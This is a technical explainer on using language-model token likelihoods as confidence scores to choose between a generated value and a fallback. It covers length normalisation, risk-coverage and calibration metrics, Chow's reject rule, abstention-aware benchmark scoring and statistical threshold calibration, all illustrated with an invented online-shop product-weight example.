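# Using a model's output likelihood to choose between a generated value and a safe fallback

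## Generated values, likelihoods and fallbacks

A generative language model assigns a probability to everything it writes. Software that uses the model can use this probability to choose between the generated value (a date, a weight, a variable name, a code edit) and a fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of using that value. The literature has several names for this choice, including selective prediction, the reject option and abstention.

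An online shop lists a weight for each product, but the supplier left the weight of one cast-iron casserole blank. The shop has a model fill it in from the product description, and the model generates "2.350 kg including the glass lid". The system combines the probabilities of the words and digits in that answer into a confidence score and compares it with a threshold that the shop set beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the product page shows the generated weight. Otherwise it shows a fallback, which might be a blank, a range such as "2 to 3 kg", or a weight measured by an employee. The shop uses a fallback because a wrong weight looks exactly like a right one, so customers pay the wrong postage and nobody notices, whereas anyone can see a blank. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, argues that in invoices and compliance documents, too, a silently wrong value is more dangerous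 than a visibly absent one.

### From token probabilities to a confidence score

A model writes in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) applies this to two-digit numbers. The probability of "23" is the probability that "2" comes first times the probability that "3" follows it. The probability of "2" as the first token includes the probabilities of 2, 20 and 23, so the study counts the answer as 2 only when the next token ends the output. Similarly, a near-certain "2" at the start of the casserole's weight doesn't show whether the rest of the number is right.

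Software usually adds log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities as the formula does. A log-probability of zero means the token is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely.

The product has an obvious drawback, which is that it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.99 give 0.90 and a hundred give 0.37, although no single token is in doubt. The usual remedy is the mean log-probability,

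$$s(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $T$ the number of tokens in the output $y$. Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, use this score for product attributes at Amazon. Undoing the logarithm turns it into the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which appears in *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of generated code, as length-normalised sequence probability. Another option is to keep only the smallest token probability, on the reasoning that one doubtful token can spoil an answer.

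These scores can differ widely. Suppose the casserole's weight is split into ten tokens (2, the decimal point, 3, 5, 0, kg, including, the, glass, lid), and the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.30 and each of the other tokens 0.99. The product is 0.99⁹ × 0.30, or 0.27. The geometric mean is the tenth root of that, 0.88. The minimum is 0.30. A threshold of 0.80 on the geometric mean would accept the weight, even though the doubtful digit determines whether the stated weight is 2.35 kg or 2.85 kg. Ten more tokens with a probability of 0.99 after "lid" would raise the geometric mean to 0.93 without making the digit any more likely to be correct.

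The minimum errs in the other direction. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lowest Span Confidence* that it can flag a rare but correct name, or a word that the tokeniser splits oddly. Their compromise averages the probabilities within each word, then over each pair of neighbouring words, and takes the lowest pair average. It detects a run of doubtful words better than a single doubtful digit. For the casserole it gives 0.92, higher than the geometric mean, because the four high-probability characters in "2.350" outweigh the doubtful one.

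The geometric mean also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B write one digit per token, while LLaMA3.1-8B uses longer chunks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports three-digit groups for GPT-5 and single digits for Gemini 2.5. If "350" were one token, the casserole's weight would have eight tokens, and the same product of 0.27 would give a geometric mean of 0.85 instead of 0.88, even though the pan and the evidence are unchanged.

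Some kinds of token also routinely score higher than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which measures models' certainty while they reason, reports that the top candidate from Qwen3-8B has an average log-probability of −0.014 for digits and −0.230 for words that carry meaning, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.79. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore reject values for a "material" field much more often than for a "weight" field, regardless of how accurate either is. Brackets and field labels also distort the average, because the model has almost no alternatives to them. Mansoori and colleagues remove such formatting before averaging.

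When a model generates a whole product record at once, a single score for the record is little help in deciding whether to keep one value, such as the product's weight. *Confidence-Aware Sub-Structure Beam Search (CABS)* (2024) therefore estimates confidence for each attribute. *SAGE* (2023), an earlier catalogue system, takes the most probable outputs and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so the top output's score depends on how its probability compares with the others'.

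All of this requires access to the model's token probabilities. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI as providers that return log-probabilities for each token. It colours the text by probability for auditors, with dark green for 0.8 and above. Probabilities for alternatives to the chosen token may be harder to get. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* uses the top five candidates and excludes cases from its full-distribution analyses when the valid answers among those five have a total probability below 0.90.

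### Measuring what a threshold does

Ten invented weights are enough to define the basic measures. The score is the geometric mean and the threshold is 0.80.

| Product | Score | Generated weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.99 | right | emitted |
| Desk lamp | 0.97 | right | emitted |
| Office chair | 0.95 | right | emitted |
| Toaster | 0.93 | right | emitted |
| Backpack | 0.91 | right | emitted |
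| Casserole | 0.88 | wrong | emitted |
| Yoga mat | 0.82 | right | emitted |
| Tent | 0.74 | wrong | withheld |
| Blender | 0.66 | right | withheld |
| Bookcase | 0.51 | wrong | withheld |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system emits the generated value, here 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among emitted values. Here it is one in seven, or 14%, compared with 30% without a threshold. The value for the casserole was a confident error, meaning it was wrong but scored above the threshold. The blender is a case of needless withholding, because the shop discarded its correct weight.

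Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the casserole and reduces selective risk to zero, but it also removes the yoga mat and lowers coverage to 50%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, an evaluation method that Kumar credits to Geifman and El-Yaniv. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. The AURC for the ten weights is about 0.11, compared with an average of 0.30 for a random ordering. The choice of threshold depends on how much worse a wrong weight is than a blank.

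AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seven right and three wrong weights make 21 right-wrong pairs, and the right weight scores higher in 18 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.86.

Scores can rank outputs well even if they are useless as probabilities. Mejer and Crammer (2011), in *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction*, distinguish relative confidence, which only supports comparisons between outputs, from absolute confidence, which matches observed frequency. Calibrated scores are absolute, so nine in ten values with a score of 0.9 are right. The scores for the ten weights average 0.84, but only 70% of the weights are right, so the scores are too high (though ten cases are far too few to establish this in practice). Halving every score would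 ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

Likelihood scores from real models can also rank answers fairly well while being poorly calibrated. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) scores answers to questions about documents in five combinations of model and subject area. AUROC ranges from 0.65 to 0.81, which is usable. Expected calibration error ranges from 0.49 to 0.72, where zero is perfect. This metric groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers. A threshold of 0.9 on such a score therefore sorts answers fairly well, but the answers that pass may be right far less than 90% of the time.

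AUROC can also be used to compare ways of combining token likelihoods into one score. Qiao and colleagues tested perplexity (a rescaled mean log-probability), the minimum and their own pairwise score with Llama-2-7B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, all three had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.83 by one of the study's two criteria of correctness. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that contains the answer, the pairwise score reached 0.84 and the minimum 0.75, but perplexity fell to 0.39, which means it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. No method is a safe choice for a new task without a test on that task.

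Some confident errors can't be detected with any of these scores. If text-recognition software misreads a printed "2.850" as "2.350", the model may copy the misreading with a likelihood of 0.99 on every digit, because it is faithfully transcribing the wrong input. Kumar traces many extraction errors to this kind of damage, in unreadable scans and ambiguous layouts.

### What the system does instead

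For the casserole, the shop has several fallbacks to choose from, and they leave the customer knowing different things.

- A blank, or a placeholder such as UNKNOWN or "weight not available". The customer sees that something is missing and can ask. It says nothing about the pan.
- A rule-based default, such as the typical weight of a casserole of that diameter. The field looks complete, and unless the shop labels the figure as an estimate, the customer will take it for the weight of this particular pan.
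- A less specific statement. The doubt concerns the first decimal, so "between 2 and 3 kg" keeps the part that the model was sure of, and the customer can see how rough it is.
- Another model, usually larger and more expensive. The customer gets a specific value again, with no sign that a first attempt failed, and the second model can be wrong too.
- A person. Kumar's system sends low-scoring fields to human review. The reviewer knows that the field is suspect; the customer eventually gets a figure that somebody has looked at.

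When the fallback is a second, larger model, using it is worthwhile only where the small model is wrong and the large one is right, so the confidence score has to predict those cases rather than all of the small model's errors. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a study of such hand-offs in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, uses AUROC to measure how well a score identifies them. A score that is excellent at finding the small model's errors can still do poorly on this test if the large model fails on the same questions.

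A model can also leave a field empty without any threshold. The extraction prompt in *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* (2026) instructs the model to write "null" if the product text does not describe the attribute, and *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (2026) trains its models on examples that include such nulls. A null produced this way is the model's own answer. It has a likelihood like any other output, and it can be wrong, for instance when the description does state the weight.

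Mansoori and colleagues use separate labels for two kinds of missing value. ABSTAIN means that the model answered "no value", while REJECTED means that the model generated a value but the system suppressed it for its low score. Both may look like the same blank on the product page, but they need different fixes. The shop needs a better description from the supplier after a correct ABSTAIN, but may only need someone to check the generated value after a REJECTED. Combining the two also distorts the statistics, because every value suppressed needlessly then counts as a false "no value".

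Text generators used fallbacks before they had likelihood scores to trigger them. In the 1990s, rule-based generators often had to produce a sentence without all the information the grammar required, so their builders chose defaults by hand. *Two-Level, Many-Paths Generation* (Knight and Hatzivassiloglou, 1995) describes the defaults in PENMAN, a generator used to translate Japanese newspapers into English. Japanese often leaves definiteness and time unmarked, so PENMAN fell back on "the" and the present tense. It also put "at" before points in time and used "it" as a placeholder for a missing object. "The" was a sensible default because it goes with almost any noun, but it is only about twice as common as "a" and "an", so the guess was often wrong. The defaults also took time to write and produced mediocre prose. Knight and Hatzivassiloglou replaced them with likelihood scores. For one sentence,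 they had PENMAN generate all 3,456 versions that the missing information allowed. They scored each version with word-pair statistics from 46 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, correcting for length because longer sentences otherwise score lower. "The new company plans to launch it in February" ranked first, and a version with "at February" ranked 400th. Their method always output one of the candidates, whereas selective prediction returns to a default when even the best candidate scores too low.

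### The rule as a line of code

Kizito (2026), in *Turn*, builds the rule into a programming language for software agents. One of the example programs has an "analyst" process assess a position in Nvidia shares, and substitutes the fixed verdict "FAIR" when confidence is below 0.7. Reduced to its core, in Turn's syntax, the pattern looks like this:

```
struct Verdict { rating: Str };

let verdict = infer Verdict { "Assess this position: " + market_data };

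if confidence verdict < 0.7 {
    return Verdict { rating: "FAIR" };
}
return verdict;
```

The `infer` expression sends the prompt to a model and checks only that the reply has the declared form, here a record with one text field. The `confidence` operator then returns a score between 0 and 1, which Turn takes from the provider's log-probabilities or from an explicit confidence field. If the provider supplies neither, the score is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, a program connected to such a provider would always answer "FAIR", and the output would not show why.

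Turn also carries scores through calculations. When a program adds two uncertain numbers, Turn multiplies their scores, so two values that each pass at 0.8 give a sum with a score of 0.64, which triggers the fallback. A logical "and" takes the lower of the two scores. Values that did not come from a model, including the substituted "FAIR", get a score of 1.0, meaning certain. A later confidence check would therefore treat the default as more trustworthy than any verdict from the model.

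Kizito's tests confirm that the fallback branch runs at a score of 0.45 and not at 0.92. The tests use scores set by hand, so they don't show whether a verdict at 0.92 is right more often than one at 0.45. Kizito also doesn't justify the 0.7 threshold, for example by comparing the loss from a bad trade with the loss from a bland "FAIR".

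## Theory: what the costs of error and of withholding imply

Any threshold implies a ratio between the cost of giving a wrong value and the cost of withholding a value, even if nobody calculated it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The same rule applies to the choice between a generated value and a placeholder.

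### Chow's rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the generated value is right. A wrong value costs $E$, a placeholder costs $W$, and a right value costs nothing. Emitting the value then costs $(1-p)E$ on average, while withholding it always costs $W$. Emitting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < W, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{W}{E}.$$

Suppose a wrong weight costs the online shop 10 euros in postage and refunds, and a blank costs 1 euro in customer questions. The threshold is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. Publishing a weight with a probability of 0.95 costs 50 cents on average, which is less than the blank. At 0.80 it costs 2 euros, so the blank is better. If a blank costs 4 euros, perhaps because many customers give up on the purchase, the threshold falls to 0.6, and the shop should publish even weights that have a one in three chance of being wrong. If a blank costs as much as a wrong weight,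 the threshold is zero and the shop should always publish the weight.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) set the cost of an error to 1 and call the cost of rejection $c$, which makes the threshold $1-c$. They restrict $c$ to values below 0.5, because above that the rule can accept answers that are more likely wrong than right. They also point out that applying the rule doesn't require the exact value of $p$, only whether it is above the threshold. With $c = 0.2$, an answer is accepted whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

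Small mistakes about $p$ cost little because the two options cost almost the same near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, publishing a weight whose true probability is 0.88 costs the shop an average of 20 cents more than using the fallback. Publishing one whose true probability is 0.30 costs an average of 6 euros more, so most of the loss comes from large overestimates of $p$.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. If the shop raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.91, the additional weights it withholds have a probability of about 0.905, so about 9.5% of them are wrong. Adding up the errors for each such step from a given threshold to 1 gives the error rate at that threshold without labelled examples, if the probabilities are accurate.

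### When the fallback is a default that may be right

A rule-based default is sometimes right. Call the probability of that $q$ and the cost of a wrong default $D$. The default costs $(1-q)D$ on average, so the shop should emit the generated value when

$$p > 1 - (1-q)\frac{D}{E}.$$

If a wrong default does as much harm as a wrong generated value, $D$ equals $E$ and the condition becomes $p > q$. The shop uses whichever value is more likely to be right, so the threshold varies across the catalogue. If the typical weight is right for only 20% of casseroles, a generated weight with a probability of 0.3 is an improvement. For a ream of printer paper, the default may be right 95% of the time, and a generated weight will rarely improve on it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the rejection cost $c(x)$ depends on the case $x$ and the threshold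 is $1-c(x)$. Setting $c(x) = 1-q$ produces the rule for defaults.

The estimate of $q$ has to use the same evidence as the estimate of $p$. For example, if the description is clearly for half a ream, the 95% figure no longer applies to that product. When the default and the generated value differ, at most one can be exactly right, so $p + q$ cannot exceed 1.

A wrong default is often less harmful than a wrong generated value, especially if the shop labels defaults as estimates. With $E$ at 10 euros and $q$ at 0.2, halving the cost of a wrong default, $D$, to 5 euros raises the threshold from 0.20 to 0.60. The threshold also rises when customers can notice the mistake more easily. If 80% of customers spot a wrong estimate before they pay, at a cost of 1 euro each, and the other 20% cost the shop the full 10 euros, the average wrong default costs 2.80 euros and the threshold is about 0.78.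 But if customers trust the default more than they would trust a generated weight, $D$ can exceed $E$, which puts the threshold below $q$.

A blank may still be better than either value. The threshold always depends on the cheapest available fallback. In the last example, the default costs 2.24 euros on average and a blank costs 1 euro, so the shop should use the blank and keep its threshold of 0.9.

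The formula can also be used to judge the 0.7 threshold for the fixed "FAIR" verdict in Kizito's trading example. If some other verdict has a probability of 0.7, the probability that "FAIR" is right is at most 0.3. The threshold therefore makes sense only if a wrong "FAIR" costs less than about 43% of what another wrong verdict costs, which may well be true because "FAIR" is such a bland rating.

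### A scoring scheme with the threshold built in

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to tests of language models. They propose that each question should include a threshold $t$ and the scoring that goes with it. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

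$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

This is Chow's rule measured from a different starting point. With $E = 10$ and $W = 1$, a right weight is 1 euro better than a blank and a wrong weight is 9 euros worse, which matches the gain of 1 and the penalty of 9 at a threshold of 0.9. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), mostly uses an equivalent scheme in which a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$. The makers of the code editor Cursor train its suggestion model with a reward of the same general form.

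Ordinary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which corresponds to a threshold of zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it still has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. They argue that developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and so end up with models that guess. The 2026 version of their paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, got more than three quarters of it wrong, and still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

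They argue that a hidden penalty would not solve the problem, because no single model can be best for every possible penalty unless it knows which one applies. If the question includes the threshold, one model can in principle guess on an exam and withhold an answer elsewhere.

### Replies and tests

The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading but lists two other causes: fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities, and human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Changing the benchmarks would leave both in place.

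In practice, models may not follow a threshold stated in a prompt. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues gave thresholds to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response in 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain and almost ignoring the threshold. Moon then gave them the probability that a candidate answer was right,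 so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The software prompted each model to judge whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and compared that probability with $t$. As expected, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly outscored the prompt with the abstention line. At 0.75 the difference was too small to show which was better, and when the labelled examples came from a different set of questions, the external threshold could do worse than always abstaining. Code can guarantee that the system applies the threshold, but the result still depends on the quality of the probability.

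This evidence weighs against writing "answer only if you are 90% sure" in a prompt and relying on the model to apply that threshold. It doesn't refute the case against ordinary grading, because developers had not trained these models on the proposed scoring.

Announced payoffs can still help. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.7. The prompt also asked models to state their confidence and gave them some principles about truthfulness. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, the full prompt beat the best ordinary confidence threshold by 28.7% at equal coverage. For GPT-5 mini, though, a plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly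 better, at 0.48 against 0.44. The reward for abstaining had more influence than any other part of the prompt, which fits Moon's finding that offering abstention matters more than the exact reward for it.

### Scoring confidence over a range of costs

A shop that knows its costs needs only one threshold, but someone who publishes a model doesn't know what its users' errors will cost. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, therefore average the scoring scheme over every threshold from 0 to 1. BAS stands for Behavioral Alignment Score. If a model reports a confidence of $s$, a user with threshold $t$ accepts the answer whenever $t \le s$. A right answer earns 1 point for each such threshold, which adds up to $s$. A wrong answer earns

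$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s).$$

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at a confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9, and −3.62 at 0.99. Abstaining at every threshold scores 0.

The expected score is highest when the reported confidence $s$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. This follows from setting the derivative of the expected score, $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, to zero. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected score is 0.34 if the reported confidence is 0.70, 0.05 if it is 0.95, and $-0.39$ if it is 0.99.

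The ten invented weights from the shop have a BAS of 0.42. If the wrong casserole weight had a score of 0.99 instead of 0.88, the BAS would fall to 0.18. BAS shows the same sensitivity with real models. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost identical calibration errors (68.1% and 68.8%) and risk-coverage areas (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

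All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The confidence scores were numbers the models generated when prompted, so the results don't directly measure token likelihoods. The uniform average also gives tolerant and cautious users equal weight. Wu and colleagues offer a weighted version for safety-critical uses. A shop with a known threshold of 0.9 would do better to score its system at that threshold alone.

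### What the rule takes for granted

Chow's rule requires known costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the costs are usually unknown and that the probabilities can't be known exactly in practice either. For chatbots, Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidelines only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking implies only that $W$ lies between 0 and $E$, so the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

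The cost of an error also depends on the kind of mistake. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and overstating that capacity is worse than understating it. When errors differ in this way, the system should follow the general rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* and abstain when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose a generated weight has a 5% chance of a small slip that costs 4 euros and a 1% chance of a misplaced decimal point that costs 100 euros. Publishing it costs 1.20 euros on average, so if leaving the field blank costs 1 euro, the blank is better, even though the weight has a 94% chance of being right.

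The cost of a blank, $W$, depends on how customers interpret it. If they read "weight not available" as a sign of care, they will ask the shop, and $W$ stays near 1 euro. If they take it as a sign of carelessness and buy elsewhere, $W$ may rise to 4 euros, and the threshold should fall to 0.6. Blanks can also raise the cost of an error, $E$, because customers who learn that the shop leaves out doubtful weights may stop checking the ones it publishes. If $E$ doubles to 20 euros while $W$ stays at 1, the threshold rises to 0.95. A shop that measures its costs before introducing blanks may therefore need to measure them again afterwards.

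The rule also treats each case separately. If errors occur together, for instance because one supplier's template is faulty, the average cost doesn't change as long as the costs add up, but days with very high total costs become more likely. The rule fails when the cost of one decision depends on others. If a single missing weight prevents the shop from quoting postage for an order of five products, the other four weights are of little use. If the fallback is a human reviewer, the cost of each referral rises once the reviewer has more cases than they have time to review.

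Finally, $p$ must be a true probability of being right. In the example of the ten invented weights, the shop's scores are too high for how often the weights are right. With $E = 10$ and $W = 4$, the rule gives a threshold of 0.6. If the shop applied that threshold directly to its scores, it would emit nine weights, two of them wrong, at a total cost of 24 euros. A threshold of 0.9 would cost only 20 euros.

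### Likelihood is not the probability of being right

The mismatch has a deeper cause than a badly adjusted scale. A language model learns which strings are likely to occur in text, but Chow's rule needs the probability that a string's claim is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains how large this gap is in Kalai and Vempala's influential mathematical account of hallucination, which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it generates statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not Wikipedia is correct.

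Likelihood can be too low for a true value because several strings may express it. If a model gives "2.35 kg", "2.350 kg" and "2350 g" a probability of 0.3 each, it puts 0.9 on the same weight, but no single string scores above 0.3. Likelihood can also be too high for a false value. If suppliers usually leave the lid out of a casserole's listed weight, a model trained on their listings will assign a high likelihood to the weight without the lid, and the customer will pay the wrong postage even though the model predicted the listing correctly.

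Kalai and colleagues do prove a connection between likelihood and validity, under the assumption that the training text contains no errors. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement if its probability exceeds $1/N_{\text{false}}$, where $N_{\text{false}}$ is the number of plausible false statements. They test it on a half-and-half mixture of true statements and random false ones. If $m$ is the share that it misclassifies, then

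$$\text{share of generated statements that are false} \;\ge\; 2m - \frac{N_{\text{valid}}}{N_{\text{false}}} - \delta.$$

$N_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. A pretrained model whose likelihoods cannot separate true from false statements must therefore generate falsehoods.

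Birthdays are the standard example. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a well-calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365. A threshold of 0.9 would reject every such guess, so low likelihood can be a useful sign that the model lacks the information. The theorem does not guarantee that a statement with high likelihood is true.

Later training can make a model's probabilities a less reliable guide to its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, where each answer is a single letter and so can't be phrased several ways, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. Before using a threshold of 0.9, a shop therefore has to check, on products whose weights it knows, how often weights scored at 0.9 are correct.

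## Theory: choosing a threshold from a labelled sample

For this check, the shop needs a calibration sample of products whose true weights it knows and which it does not use for training or testing. The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Have the model generate a weight for each product, and record the confidence score and whether the weight is right.
2. Sort the products by score.
3. At each candidate threshold, compute the selective risk.
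4. Choose the lowest threshold at which selective risk is within the target, because it has the highest coverage.
5. Apply that threshold once to a fresh labelled sample and measure the error rate there.

The shop now sets a target for selective risk instead of assigning costs to errors and blanks. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer this approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* because costs are often hard to state. Their example is a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver.

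Suppose the shop has 1,000 products with known weights, a target of 5% and four candidate thresholds. The counts are invented.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 14 | 2.8% |
| 0.85 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 36 | 4.8% |

Step 4 selects 0.80, with a coverage of 75%.

### Why the observed error rate is too hopeful

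The 4.8% is probably an understatement of the true error rate, because the shop chose the threshold for its low error rate in this sample. Suppose the true error rate at 0.80 is 5.5%. About 28% of samples with 750 accepted weights would still have an observed rate of 5% or less. The shop would choose 0.80 only in those samples, where the observed rate is below the true one.

The effect shows up in real data. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an existing rule that works much like step 4 with a small safety margin. On TriviaQA, with a target error rate of 5%, the error rate on test questions was between 5.2% and 7.3% for all four models. The rule accepted only 3% to 14% of the answers, so there were few errors to count when setting the threshold.

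Step 5 removes the bias because the fresh sample was not used to choose the threshold. Each fresh sample works only once, because if the threshold fails and the shop tries another one on the same sample, that sample becomes part of the selection.

### How many cases a guarantee takes

Even an unbiased sample can understate the error rate by chance. In the earlier example of ten weights, all five weights above 0.90 were right, but that would still happen about 5% of the time if the true error rate were 45%.

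To certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs a result that would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. At that rate, the probability of no errors in $n$ accepted values is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 0.05 at $n = 299$. So 299 accepted values without an error are enough if the shop fixed the threshold in advance. If one of the values is wrong, the shop needs 473.

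Trying 20 thresholds on the same sample gives 20 chances of passing by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of attempts, so each threshold has to pass at 0.25%. This means $0.99^n$ must fall below 0.0025, which requires 597 accepted values without an error. The required number grows slowly as more thresholds are tried, reaching 986 for 1,000 thresholds.

These numbers count only accepted values, so at a coverage of 50% the shop has to label about twice as many products. A looser target requires far fewer labels. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 error-free values for one threshold and 117 for 20 thresholds.

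### Guarantees with high probability

Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this reasoning into an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, building on the risk-coverage approach of El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). The user sets a target risk and a permitted probability of failure, $\delta$. The algorithm sorts the labelled cases by score and starts near the middle. It counts the errors above that point and uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. If the limit is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps, and the algorithm allots a thirteenth of $\delta$ to each.

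They tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of images. With a 1% target and $\delta$ at 0.001, the chosen threshold had an error rate of 0.79% on the calibration images and 0.92% on fresh ones, and it accepted 79% of the fresh images. The fresh error rate was higher than the calibration rate for five of the six targets, but it never exceeded the calculated limit. The algorithm works with any score, but the limit can be far from the target if the score ranks cases badly.

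Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, generalise the idea to other kinds of error and to systems with several thresholds. They treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject, namely that its true risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. For selective risk, the p-value of threshold $j$ is

$$p_j = \Pr\{\text{Bin}(N_j, \alpha) \le K_j\},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of accepted cases and $K_j$ the number of errors among them. It is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$.

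For the shop's four thresholds and a target of 5%, the p-values are 0.007, 0.011, 0.14 and 0.44, from strictest to loosest. With four candidates and 95% confidence, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0125 or less. Only 0.95 and 0.90 pass, so the shop should use 0.90. Its coverage is 50% instead of the 75% estimated in step 4, because a sample of this size is too small to justify a looser threshold at 95% confidence.

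The guarantee applies to all passing thresholds at once, so the shop may pick any of them, including the one with the highest coverage. If many shops each drew a sample and followed this procedure, at most 5% of them would choose a threshold whose true selective risk exceeded the target. If no threshold passes, the shop has to withhold everything, collect more labels or accept a looser target.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that testing in a fixed order retained more. The shop would start at 0.95 and move down, testing each threshold at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. The result here is the same, because 0.85 fails either way. The shop has to choose the order before looking at the errors, and the starting threshold must accept enough cases to pass. If it accepts only 40,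 even zero errors would not certify a 5% error rate, and the procedure stops immediately.

### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the expected loss on the next case. If the loss is 1 for publishing a wrong weight and 0 otherwise, their rule chooses the lowest threshold $t$ for which

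$$\frac{k(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ is the size of the calibration sample and $k(t)$ the number of wrong weights published at that threshold. The added 1 treats the next product as though its weight will be wrong. With 1,000 products and a target of 5%, the rule permits 49 wrong weights, so 0.80 passes easily with 36.

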